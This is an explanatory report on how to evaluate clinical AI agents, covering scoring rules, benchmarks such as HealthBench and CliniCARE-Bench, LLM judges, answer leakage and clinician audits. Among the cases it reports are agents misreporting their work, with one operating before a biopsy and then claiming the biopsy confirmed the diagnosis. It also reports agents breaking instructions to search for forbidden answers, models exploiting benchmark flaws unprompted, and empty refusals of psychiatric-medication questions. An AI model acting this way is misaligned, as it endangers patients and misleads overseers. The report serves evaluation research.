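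Other results are better evidence of scattered points. The models met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of those specific to the case. In 2,608 of 27,500 answers, about 9%, the model met 8 or 9 criteria and received no credit. Four fifths of the criteria these answers missed were specific to the case. In one case, a patient on cancer immunotherapy may have developed lung inflammation from the drug. The models met 27.6% of the criteria on average, but all of them left out the same specialist tests and steps for managing the drug's side effects.

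Every criterion counts equally, so an agent can still reach the threshold without meeting the most important one. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave criterion weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work. The table shows the chest-pain example scored under all four rules, with a threshold of four of the nine criteria.

| Scoring rule | Answer A (correct triage) | Answer B (missed triage) |
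|---|---|---|
| Summed points | 47% | 62% |
| Threshold of four criteria | 0% | 67% |
| Groups | 47% | 26% |
| Gate on triage | 47% | 0% |

The threshold makes the ranking worse here because A meets only three criteria and B meets seven. Switching to threshold scoring makes the test harder but not necessarily safer.

### Gains on one measure, losses on another

A scoring rule may also leave out a quality entirely, so a change to the agent can raise the score at that quality's expense. For example, the earlier prompt against overconfident answers cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points by the main judge's count. It tells the model to list the evidence it has and lacks, decide whether the information is sufficient, and withhold a firm diagnosis or treatment if it is not. But an agent that declined every question would show no overconfidence.

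*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* therefore also counted correct diagnoses in cases where the model had all the information it needed. They fell from 80.3% to 50.3%, and the share of cases in which the model withheld a diagnosis rose from 12.7% to 46.4%. The cost depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Fall in unsafe overconfidence, in points | Fall in correct diagnoses, in points |
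|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.0 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.0 | 58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3 | 2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.3 | 10 |

The trade-off looks worthwhile for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. But Gemini 3.5 Flash became nearly useless on these cases, with correct diagnoses falling from 75% to 17%. A developer who tested the prompt only on GPT-5.5 would have missed this. The overall fall of 30 points is also a poor summary. The unweighted average of the four falls is about 19 points, so Gemini's cases probably made up nearly half of the sample.

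The prompt did change the models' behavior in useful ways. The share of answers with a potentially harmful treatment recommendation fell from 13.2% to 3.3%, and the share that asked for missing information rose from 10.6% to 63.8%. These figures come from the same strict judge as the main result. A different model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the diagnoses, and no clinician checked its grades, so the size of the loss is provisional too.

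Older measures of word overlap can also disagree with other judgments of quality. In *When Metrics Disagree*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 5,000 doctor-patient conversations generated by ChatGPT. They compared the model's replies with reference replies in 84 conversations. BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, rose from 0.003 to 0.022, and four other overlap measures also improved significantly.

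GPT-4 rated replies to 20 questions and gave the original model slightly higher ratings on all four qualities. For accuracy, the ratings were 2.80 out of 5 before fine-tuning and 2.65 after. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the study does not show that the replies got worse. Fine-tuning may mainly have taught the model to imitate the wording of its training data, which would raise word overlap without improving the advice.

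### What an average hides

An average score can also hide a decline in a small group of cases. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), an analysis in *BMJ Mental Health*, found 332 mental health conversations among the 5,000 in HealthBench. Roughly 89 of them (26.8%) were about postpartum depression, 15 (4.5%) about suicidal crisis, 5 (1.5%) about eating disorders and 3 (0.9%) about psychosis.

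Suppose a new version of an agent scores 60 points lower on the 15 conversations about suicidal crisis and 1 point higher on all the others. Its HealthBench score still rises by about 0.8 points. Even the average for the 332 mental health conversations falls by only 1.8 points, which a reader could easily attribute to chance.

HealthBench does not label conversations by specialty, so the number about mental health depends on how the topic is defined. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had a language model search for relevant conversations and three clinicians vote on them. Their definition included topics such as sleep, dementia and ADHD, and they found 610 conversations, 19 of them on suicidality or self-harm. If scores on those 19 vary as much as in the rest of the set, the 95% interval around their average is about 12 points either way. HealthBench therefore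 has too few conversations on suicidality or self-harm to detect anything but a very large change in scores on them.

Overall scores are a better guide to performance on mental health as a whole. In the *BMJ Mental Health* analysis, mental health scores differed from overall scores by between −3.4 and +4.7 points. Flathers and colleagues also found that their results closely matched published HealthBench scores. With the same judge, GPT-4.1 scored 48.3 on the mental health conversations and 48 on the full benchmark.

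Newer models did not always score higher. Kimi K3 scored 56.8 on the mental health conversations, compared with 62.7 for Kimi K2.6. Claude Fable 5 scored 2.9 points below Claude Opus 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.4 points below GPT-5.5, although the last difference is marginal. All three developers had reported gains on general benchmarks. These scores include no deduction for length, so shorter replies could explain part of the declines.

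An average score can also hide refusals. Claude Opus 5 returned an empty refusal in 10 of the 610 conversations, mostly to questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about patient care. Leaving those conversations out would raise its score by only 1.1 points. A psychiatrist choosing an agent would want to know about these refusals but couldn't infer them from the score.

Scores can be just as uneven across types of task. On ClinConsensus, the models' average threshold score was 36.5% for extracting information from clinical documents but 17.8% for drug interactions and contraindications. The second figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants an agent to check prescriptions.

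### Rescoring the same verdicts

A developer who has kept the grader's result for each criterion can recalculate a gain under another scoring rule, or for a single group of patients, without running the agent again. Flathers and colleagues have published the list of their 610 conversations, so anyone with stored HealthBench results can calculate the mental health score.

Even a stricter rule may not reveal every loss. Suppose the old version of an agent gets triage right in 80 of 100 cases like the chest-pain example and includes half of the extras. The new version gets triage right in only 76 cases but includes 65% of the extras. The summed score rises from 59% to 68%. With a gate on triage, the score still rises from 52% to 57%, assuming the extras are equally common whether or not the triage is right. Four more patients in every 100 now get the wrong triage advice, which only a separate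 pass rate for the triage criterion shows.

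## Checking how the agent reached its result

An agent can reach a correct result by an unsafe route. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (Ding, Jiang et al., 2026) describes a simulated cancer case in which GPT-5.6 Terra carried out the main operation before it had seen the biopsy result. It then opened the pathology report, which showed an invasive carcinoma, and wrote that the biopsy had confirmed the diagnosis before surgery. The diagnosis was right and the summary sounds sensible, but the log of tool calls shows that the operation came first.

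When a model answers a single question, a doctor can check the answer before anything happens to the patient. An agent takes actions before it reaches a diagnosis, and an unsafe action does harm even if the diagnosis is correct. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to check whether the agent chooses sensible actions at the right time, avoids unsafe ones, and spares the patient unnecessary tests and costs.

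Even if a faulty method gives the right answer for one patient, it is likely to fail on another. Suppose an agent has to decide whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, but it counts from the time the doctor ordered the scan. If the scan followed within the hour and the blood values rose the next day, the answer is still right. If the scan took place 20 hours after the order and the values rose 40 hours after the scan, the agent counts 60 hours and wrongly answers no.

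### Correct verdicts from prohibited shortcuts

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built *CliniCARE-Bench* to score both the agent's investigation and its final answer. The benchmark has 25 scenarios, including the CT question, with 30 patients each. These 750 cases come from de-identified records at one academic medical center. The agent searches the patient's record and a set of clinical guidelines, then answers yes, no, "indeterminate: lack of data" or "indeterminate: medically ambiguous".

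For each scenario, clinicians listed required steps and prohibited shortcuts, such as treating the time of an order as the time of the procedure or inferring a diagnosis from an administrative code alone. Defect-free accuracy counts a verdict only if it is correct and the agent took no prohibited shortcuts. Over-commitment is the share of indeterminate cases in which the system answered yes or no. The table shows seven of the 16 systems tested.

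| System | Accuracy | Defect-free accuracy | Over-commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2% | 67.5% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 72.9% | 59.1% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 71.9% | 60.0% | 42.0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Every system lost between 4.8 and 14.8 points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, about one correct verdict in five rested on a prohibited shortcut, compared with one in sixteen for GPT-5.5. The newer of the two Gemini Flash models is 1.0 point higher on accuracy but 0.9 points lower on defect-free accuracy. Both differences could be due to chance, but a developer who compared the two versions on accuracy alone would report an improvement.

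All 16 systems also gave definite answers too readily. They did so in 21.3% to 55.3% of the indeterminate cases, but withheld a definite answer in only 7.3% to 16.5% of the cases where the record supported one. The published rates are consistent with 150 indeterminate cases and 600 others. An agent that never withheld an answer could therefore reach 80% accuracy, higher than any of the 16 systems, by answering the other 600 correctly.

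Running a system again on the same case is a poor safeguard because it can repeat the same error. Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times each on 148 of the cases. Depending on the system, 13.5% to 20.9% of these cases received the same wrong verdict in all three runs.

An agent can give a verdict that its investigation doesn't support. In one case, a patient with cirrhosis arrived confused, and the systems had to decide whether the record established the trigger. The patient also had fluid in the abdomen, which can become infected and cause such confusion, but nobody had taken a sample, so the correct verdict was "lack of data". Thirteen systems gave a definite answer, and seven of them ruled out the infection without a fluid result. In a shorter account of the benchmark, Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) explain that these seven relied on blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest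 X-ray.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the only system to point out that an important possibility had gone unexamined, but it still answered no, which was the wrong verdict. The three systems with the correct verdict completed none of the required steps. They would rank above GPT-5.6 Sol if only the verdict were scored, but below it if only the investigation were scored.

### A judge that is also a contestant

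*CliniCARE-Bench* uses fixed rules wherever a program can settle the question. These rules compare the verdict with the reference, check that the agent retrieved the records it cites, and confirm that each cited guideline passage exists. An LLM judge decides whether the evidence supports a claim, whether the report covers the required findings, and whether the agent took a required step or a prohibited shortcut. For steps and shortcuts, the judge reads the tool log as well as the report, so an agent gets no credit for a check it only claims to have made.

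The rules are reliable but detect few problems. Depending on the system, 95% to 100% of the guideline citations pointed to a real passage, but according to the judge, the passage supported the claim only 47% to 81% of the time.

The main judge is GPT-5.5, which is also one of the systems under test and helped to set the reference verdicts. Three agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, voted on the reference verdict for each case with access to the full marking criteria. They agreed on 556 cases and split two to one on 183, and clinicians decided the other 11. In a sample that clinicians reviewed, the reference verdict matched theirs in all 46 unanimous cases but in only 18 of 24 split ones. If that rate holds for all 183 split cases, clinicians would disagree with about 46 reference verdicts. GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 5 by half a point, or about four cases, so its vote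 on the reference verdicts could explain why it ranks first.

Chatrath and colleagues had five judges grade the required steps and prohibited shortcuts. The judges gave similar overall scores but disagreed noticeably on 16% of the criteria. Only GPT-5.5 graded whether the cited evidence supports each claim, and it gave the OpenAI systems the highest average score, 0.965, compared with 0.877 to 0.922 for the other groups. Chatrath and colleagues see no sign that GPT-5.5 favored itself, since it ranked fourth among the five OpenAI systems. But it may have favored OpenAI models in general. Philipp and colleagues found that most of their judges favored models from their own developer. Nobody has yet checked for this bias in GPT-5.5's grades by regrading with a judge from another developer.

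### Changing the evidence

A log records which evidence an agent retrieved, but not whether the evidence influenced its answer. A developer can test this by changing one important fact in a case and running the agent again. Turk (2026) did this with 224 cancer cases in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, and specified in advance how the recommendations should change.

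One of the changes concerns HER2, a protein that some breast and stomach tumors produce in excess. Drugs such as trastuzumab target it and are of little use against tumors without the excess. The test replaces "HER2-positive" with "HER2-negative" in the patient's record. An LLM judge then compares the recommendations before and after the change:

- 1 if the model drops all the HER2-targeted drugs
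- 0.5 if it drops only some of them, or mentions the change in its reasoning but keeps the drugs
- 0 if it recommends the same HER2-targeted drugs as before

The Causal Sensitivity Score is the average over all the altered cases. Turk compared it with a coverage score, which mainly measures how many of an oncologist panel's chosen treatments the model also recommends. Among six models, GPT-5 ranked first on coverage but fourth on sensitivity, while Grok 4.20 ranked last on coverage but first on sensitivity, with a score of 0.473. With only six models, the difference between the rankings could be due to chance (p = 0.36), but the sensitivity scores are low either way. On changes to tumor markers such as HER2, the models scored between 0.33 and 0.52.

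All six models did worst when the test added or removed a past operation, scoring at most 0.172. Turk calls this a universal safety blind spot, but the evidence is weak. Medical annotators reviewed 49 of these results and found that 29 came from incoherent cases, such as a patient with widespread cancer whose record now included an operation meant to cure it. A model that sensibly ignored the new entry would score 0. In other cases, the test deleted the operation from one part of the record, but later notes might still mention it. Turk also wrote the scoring rules, and no oncologist reviewed them.

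A further experiment gave the models a tool to look up the record. Five of the six then responded better to changes in surgical history, by 2.5 to 20.3 points. GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.05 even though it opened much the same sections of the record as the others, which suggests that it had trouble using the information rather than finding it. A developer who adopts this kind of test should have clinicians check the altered cases. The test should also include changes that ought to make no difference, to catch an agent that is too easily swayed.

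WARD, the benchmark that includes the premature operation, tests identifying evidence separately from acting on it, and does so without altering any facts. Ding and colleagues chose 240 points in the records of 40 real patients where doctors had faced a decision. At each point, the model receives only what was known at the time and has to pick out the relevant evidence, describe the patient's current state and propose the next actions.

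The median score across 12 models was 48.4 out of 100 for evidence, 17.7 for the patient's state and 11.8 for next actions. These numbers exaggerate the drop, because models select evidence from a numbered list but describe states and actions in their own words, which must match the reference in meaning. Three physicians who completed 50 of the decision points averaged 19.2 points higher than the models on next actions. If the models did about as well on those 50 as on the full set, the physicians scored only about 31. Strict matching therefore lowers everyone's score, but the physicians' lead is still large.

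A more direct measure includes only cases where the model had found the relevant evidence. In those cases, the models missed or contradicted 74% to 91% of the patient-state conclusions and critical actions linked to that evidence. In one case, Qwen3-14B correctly named breast cancer but judged the patient ready for discharge or follow-up, with nothing outstanding, although the pathology result had not arrived.

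Ding and colleagues also had four models manage ten whole cases with tools. Only 11.5% of the models' actions moved the case forward along its recorded course, but another 52.7% were clinically valid steps for which the record held no result. GPT-5.6 Terra had proposed better next actions than GPT-5.6 Sol at separate decision points in these cases, but clinicians rated Terra's handling of the whole cases much lower, at 2.8 against 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. A gain on single decisions may therefore not carry over to a complete case.

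### Answers that leak into the test

An agent can also reach the right answer because it has already seen it. The test questions may have been in the model's training data, or the agent may find the answers online during the test. Either way, the effect on the score is:

inflation = share of cases with leaked answers × (score on those cases − score without the leak)

If the answers to 20% of the cases have leaked and the agent scores 90% on those cases instead of 60%, its overall score rises by 6 points. Leakage can create a false gain between versions when the new version runs on a model with more recent training data, which may include a benchmark published after the old model's training ended.

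In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), a team led from Princeton University, addressed leaks from both training and searching. They used questions from Cochrane reviews, which summarize all the available studies on a medical question. To rule out leaks from training, they chose 268 reviews published after the training data of every model in their main comparison ended. To limit leaks from searching, they used a "clean room" filter to remove the Cochrane reviews and anything published after the review in question from the agent's search results.

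The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the agent's statements that the review supports, with a deduction for contradictions, and the share of the review's findings that the agent covers. Three of the systems always search, so they have no score without tools.

| System | No tools | Open web | Clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | | 0.427 | 0.315 |
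| sonar-reasoning-pro | | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |

On the open web, search tools seem to improve Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 9.1 points on a 100-point scale, but in the clean room the gain shrinks to 0.6 points. Jung reports in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* that the agents' logs showed them looking for the Cochrane reviews even though their instructions forbade it.

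The filter probably removes some legitimate evidence too, because it blocks every web page that mentions Cochrane. In a check of 150 search results and pages, about 7% of the blocked items were harmless. Part of the drop may therefore come from losing legitimate evidence rather than from blocking leaked answers.

The open-web score is more relevant to everyday use, since a doctor would want an agent to find an existing Cochrane review, while the clean-room score is more relevant to a claim that the agent can weigh the studies itself. Access to the review does not guarantee a correct summary. OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, scored 0.522 on the open web, but 50.8% of its answers contradicted the review on at least one point.

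Newer models do better, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411 in the clean room. But the choice of reviews guards against leaks only for older models, and newer models may have been trained on some of the reviews from 2025. Jung and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had retrieved a review using an identifier it had memorized, and then changed the filter to block this.

### Audits of agent benchmarks

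Sometimes the benchmark's own software is at fault. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, audited ten popular agent benchmarks for programming, web browsing and other computer tasks. Their auditing program reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks. The program was looking for flaws, so its scores don't show that published results on these benchmarks are false. But agents sometimes exploit such flaws unprompted. Wang, Li and colleagues cite tests by METR, an independent evaluator, in which two older models did so in more than 30% of runs.

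None of the ten benchmarks is medical, so the audit doesn't measure how common such flaws are in clinical ones, but it shows that a high score is weak evidence until someone has tested whether an agent can get one without doing the tasks. Many of the flaws can be fixed. On four benchmarks with a sound basic design, repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%.

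In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) offer a checklist for judging whether an agent can complete a task only by using the ability being tested, whether a passing grade means the agent succeeded, and whether the benchmark's developers report its weaknesses. Of the ten benchmarks they examined, seven failed the first criterion, seven failed the second, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

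One simple check is to run an agent that does nothing. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. The tasks it passed were deliberately impossible, and the grader checked only that the agent had changed nothing. Faults in a benchmark can also lower scores. In one part of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, changes to live websites lowered an agent's score by 28 points.

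*Automating ML for Science* (2026) shows how a project can apply the checklist. The project kept the agent away from the test data, used a separate agent to calculate the scores, and used another to inspect every run for attempts to game the evaluation.

### What to ask for in the agent's record

A reviewer needs the original log because the agent's summary may be wrong, as it was in the premature operation case. If the reviewer is comparing two versions, the developer should supply the same material for both.

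| Ask for | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Every tool call and its result, in order and with times | Treatment before a test result or consent; checks that the agent reported but never made |
| The record entry or guideline passage behind each main claim | Citations that exist but do not support the claim |
| Searches that found nothing, and tests that nobody performed | Conditions ruled out without evidence |
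| Every case in which the agent deferred or should have deferred | Definite answers that the record cannot support |
| Web pages and files the agent opened, and the date its training data ends | Leaked answers |
| What the agent could read or change in the test environment | Access to the answers or the grader |
| Paired runs with one important fact changed | Recommendations that ignore the evidence |

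Reading every log is rarely practical, but a random sample of runs with correct verdicts can reveal a common problem. If one in five correct verdicts relies on a prohibited shortcut, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a sample of 20 logs has a 99% chance of including at least one such case. At GPT-5.5's rate of one in sixteen, the chance is 72% with 20 logs and 96% with 50.

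## Combining clinicians' ratings with automated grades

Clinicians cost too much to mark every answer, and an LLM judge makes too many errors to mark them alone. When the two are combined, clinicians write the criteria and mark a sample of answers. Comparing their marks with the judge's shows how often the judge is wrong and whether it marks too high or too low. The judge then marks the rest, but clinicians take over the uncertain and high-risk cases and check a random sample of the answers the judge passed. Most of the steps below follow recommendations by Abou Mrad and colleagues, who acknowledge that the feasibility and benefits of their proposals still need testing.

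### Writing the criteria and fixing the judge

A judge that applies a rubric perfectly still misses whatever the rubric leaves out. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of an AI scribe whose note omits the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If no criterion covers follow-up instructions, the note can pass however closely the judge agrees with clinicians. They also warn that rubrics can narrow during writing because teams tend to keep the criteria that people can mark consistently. A team should therefore publish the criteria it considered and dropped.

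Evaluators can choose what belongs in the rubric by starting from the user's task. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mostly by Google employees, first describes who will use the system, what they want and which steps they take. It then lists what could go wrong with accuracy, safety and usefulness at each step. For a tool that drafts discharge summaries, a missing allergy is a safety failure, while a missing detail that would only make the summary fuller counts against usefulness. Listing each dangerous omission also gives the judge specific errors to check for.

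The team then freezes the judge's model version, prompts, example answers, settings and tools, and the rule for combining its verdicts. It must finish adjusting the judge before validation begins, or use separate answers for adjustment and validation. *PatientAgentBench* refined its rubrics after clinicians had marked the validation conversations, using the disagreements found there. If the published agreement comes from the refined rubrics, it is probably higher than it would be on new conversations.

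### Blind ratings from several clinicians

Several clinicians should grade the same answers with the same rubric as the automated judge, without seeing its grades or each other's. Blinding matters because AI suggestions can sway even experts. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

When only one clinician rates the cases, nobody can tell whether a disagreement with the automated judge is the judge's error or an ordinary difference of opinion. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists reviewed the problems an AI auditor had flagged. The urologists' agreement on which problems mattered was only slight to fair, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on whose opinion served as the standard. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues write that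 two physicians' ratings commonly diverge by 30 to 40% or more, but do not explain how they measure the difference.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a reply met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Differences in physicians' overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Replacing an unusually strict or lenient physician therefore does very little to reduce disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 points.

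More raters per case would help more. In 94.1% of cases only two physicians voted, so nearly every disagreement was a tie. A third vote would at least produce a majority.

The physicians rarely disagreed about replies that almost everyone passed (1.9%) and split much more often over borderline ones. This is partly arithmetic, because a split vote produces a middling pass rate. But if two versions of an agent both handle the easy cases well, the comparison between them depends on the borderline replies, where clinicians are least reliable.

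Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked important facts or had ambiguous wording. When the only uncertainty was medical, they disagreed in 13.4%, about the same as when there was no uncertainty (13.2%). A benchmark's developers can therefore reduce disagreement by adding the missing facts, unless a case is meant to test whether the agent asks for them. The effect is limited because these categories of uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

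### Factual and defensible disagreements

If two clinicians disagree about whether a note contains the instruction to seek emergency care, one of them has misread it. A third clinician can settle it, and the automated judge's grade can then be checked against the agreed verdict. But if they disagree about whether the note is complete enough, both may have good reasons. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend keeping such disagreements in the data and checking whether the judge's grade falls within the range of the clinicians' ratings.

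Even a calculation can have two defensible answers when guidelines differ. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, reviewed a benchmark that includes converting opioid doses into an equivalent dose of morphine. For methadone above 60 mg a day, the conversion factor is 12 in older US guidance and 4.7 in current guidance, with a warning that the result is unreliable at high doses. A daily dose of 70 mg is equivalent to 840 mg of morphine under the older guidance and 329 mg under the current guidance, and some states' guidelines appear to follow the older rule. A benchmark should specify which guideline to use or accept both answers.

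Keeping each clinician's original ratings also lets readers check whether a reported gain holds under every clinician's standard. Suppose three clinicians mark 100 answers from each version for completeness. The strictest accepts 50 answers from the old version and 54 from the new one, the second accepts 60 and 65, and the most lenient accepts 72 and 76. They disagree widely about how good the answers are, but all three find an improvement of 4 or 5 points. If the strictest clinician had instead accepted fewer answers from the new version, whether it had improved would depend on which clinician's standard the reader used.

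### Comparing the judge with clinicians on each criterion

The comparison needs separate results for each criterion. *MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides them for a Chinese benchmark of simulated online consultations. For each measure that relies on an LLM judge, two clinicians marked 200 examples using the judge's rubric. If they gave opposite verdicts or differed by more than one point on a scale, a senior clinician made the final decision. The table shows Cohen's kappa for each measure.

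| What the judge assesses | Between the two clinicians | Judge and settled verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Medication safety | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Response to follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Response to a patient's specific concern | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Value of repeating a question | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Advice on following the treatment | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Shared decision-making | 0.77 | 0.69 |

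The judge trails the clinicians by 0.06 to 0.11 on every measure. The true gap may be larger, because a settled verdict usually contains fewer errors than one clinician's opinion and is therefore easier to match.

Kappa also does not show whether the judge is lenient or strict. Suppose the answers in 100 of the 200 examples are acceptable. One judge passes all the acceptable answers and 22 unacceptable ones. Another passes 78 acceptable answers and no unacceptable ones. Both have a kappa of 0.78, but the first has a false pass rate of 0.22 and the second has a rate of zero. Qiao and colleagues report only kappa, without the four counts needed to distinguish such judges.

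A measure can agree with clinicians and still not be useful. Medication safety has the highest kappa of the measures Qiao and colleagues report, but in their test on 50 cases, a generic refusal to give medical advice scored 0.95 on it, while GPT-5.1 scored 0.91. The refusal presumably scored well because a reply that prescribes nothing cannot prescribe the wrong drug.

*PatientAgentBench* uses a looser definition of agreement. Eight clinicians scored 75 conversations between an agent and a simulated patient from 1 to 5. Three of the clinicians rated safety, triage and helpfulness, and the other five rated task completion, workflow and conversation. The benchmark's jury, made up of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, counts as agreeing if its average score is within one point of the clinicians' average. The 79% to 93% agreement mentioned earlier uses this definition.

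A tolerance of one point is wide on a five-point scale, especially because a conversation passes with a score of 3. If clinicians gave 100 conversations a 2 and the jury gave each of them a 3, the agreement rate and the false pass rate would both be 100%. A jury that gave every conversation a 3 would count as agreeing with every clinician score from 2 to 4.

In practice the jury was stricter than the clinicians, scoring clinical safety 0.95 points lower on average, workflow 0.67 lower and triage 0.52 lower. The developers consider this strictness desirable in healthcare. It does reduce the risk of passing a dangerous conversation, but an average difference cannot show whether the jury marked down the dangerous conversations or the safe ones.

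The jury matched the clinicians better than they matched one another on triage (84% compared with 70%) and on helpfulness (80% compared with 63%). This comparison favors the jury because an average of several clinicians' scores varies less than one clinician's score. The clinicians had also completed three practice rounds in which the developers analyzed where the clinicians disagreed with one another and with the jury. The clinicians could not see the jury's scores during the study itself, but the practice may have moved their standards closer to the jury's.

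The samples are also small. The study collected about 500 scores, with two to four clinicians rating each conversation on a given dimension. The scores therefore cover at most 42 conversations per dimension on average, so the 79% agreement on safety has a standard error of at least 6 points.

### Why routing needs a random audit

Once the team knows how the judge behaves, the judge can mark most of the answers. Many designs then send part of its output back to clinicians. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues combine three methods: multiple-choice benchmarks for basic knowledge, LLM judges for large numbers of free-text answers, and expert review for the most demanding cases. To save experts' time, they suggest that several automated checks could clear low-risk answers and send ambiguous or high-risk ones to clinicians. They require expert-marked data to validate the judges, but they publish no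 error rate for the answers such a system would clear.

That error rate matters because clinicians don't see the errors that the judge misses. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers, and 100 of them omit an important warning. The judge fails 25 of these, marks 15 as uncertain and passes the other 60. It also fails or marks as uncertain 50 of the 900 complete answers. Clinicians review the 90 answers that the judge failed or marked as uncertain and find 40 omissions, but they don't review the 60 incomplete answers that it passed.

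Routing alone can also create a false gain. If a new version still makes 100 omissions but the judge refers only 20 of them, clinicians will find half as many as before. The team will report a large improvement although the agent is no better.

A random audit of the answers the judge passed closes this gap. In the example, 60 of the 910 answers the judge passed (6.6%) omit the warning. If clinicians check 100 of the 910 at random and find seven omissions, the true share is probably between 3% and 14%. This estimate is rough, but it reveals a problem that routing would miss entirely.

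If clinicians check n passed answers and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. For 100 answers, that is 3%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 answers without an error. Even a 1% limit is too high for a rare but deadly mistake, so the team also needs a sample with many high-risk cases.

The results from high-risk cases belong in a separate table. If suicidal crises make up 4% of a benchmark but 40% of the answers that clinicians review, pooling the results without reweighting gives these cases ten times their weight in the benchmark.

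The auditors should not know what the judge decided. The team can hide the judge's decisions by mixing passed and failed answers in the same batch. If the team uses two judges and sends their disagreements to clinicians, it also needs to audit a sample of their agreements, since both judges can make the same mistake.

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which HealthBench cases physicians would disagree on, which could help identify the cases that need a clinician. They used features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, their best model using these features would pick out the disputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that used the meaning of the full text did no better than guessing.

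### Errors in the answer key

Clinicians may also need to check the reference answers. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues examined MedCalc-Bench, which tests models on calculating 55 medical scores from patients' case reports. Its developers used GPT-4 to extract the facts from each report and short programs to calculate the answers. Some answers were plainly wrong. One program counted a value twice when calculating the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, and in another case GPT-4 apparently confused albumin with hemoglobin.

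In the first of the review's three stages, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each of the 1,047 test answers five times and flagged 279 (26.6%) as likely errors. In the second, the same model recalculated the answers without seeing the originals. For 286 cases (27.3%), the new result differed from the original by more than 5% or the report did not contain enough information to calculate the score. The two estimates are close, but they are not independent because both come from the same model.

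In the third stage, three physicians worked through 50 cases in which the original and new answers differed sharply, with one physician per case. In most cases, the physician calculated the score without seeing either answer. The physician's score matched the new answer in 37 cases and the original answer in 10.

If all 286 disputed answers were wrong, an agent that calculated every score correctly would get only about 73% on the benchmark. An agent that had learned to reproduce the errors could score higher. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues also trained two copies of a small model. The copy trained on the original answers scored 62.6%, and the copy trained on the new answers scored 71.4%. They graded both copies against the new answers, which favored the second copy, so the difference reflects the choice of answer key more than the quality of either model.

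Because this design concentrates physicians' time on disputed cases, no physician checked the other 761, which is the usual weakness of routing. To estimate the overall error, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues assumed that the original answers in those cases were all correct, intending this as a concession to the original benchmark. If physicians had checked a random sample of 60 of these cases and found no errors, they would have shown that at most about 5% of the 761 answers, or 38, were wrong.

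### Correcting the score

Clinicians' marks can also correct the judge's score. With q as the observed pass rate, solving the earlier pass-rate formula for the share of acceptable answers, p, gives:

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. The table shows the correction applied to two versions of an agent whose observed pass rates differ by 12 points.

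| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate, q | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| True pass rate, s | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| False pass rate, f | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Corrected share, p | 0.51 ÷ 0.85 = 0.60 | 0.33 ÷ 0.55 = 0.60 |

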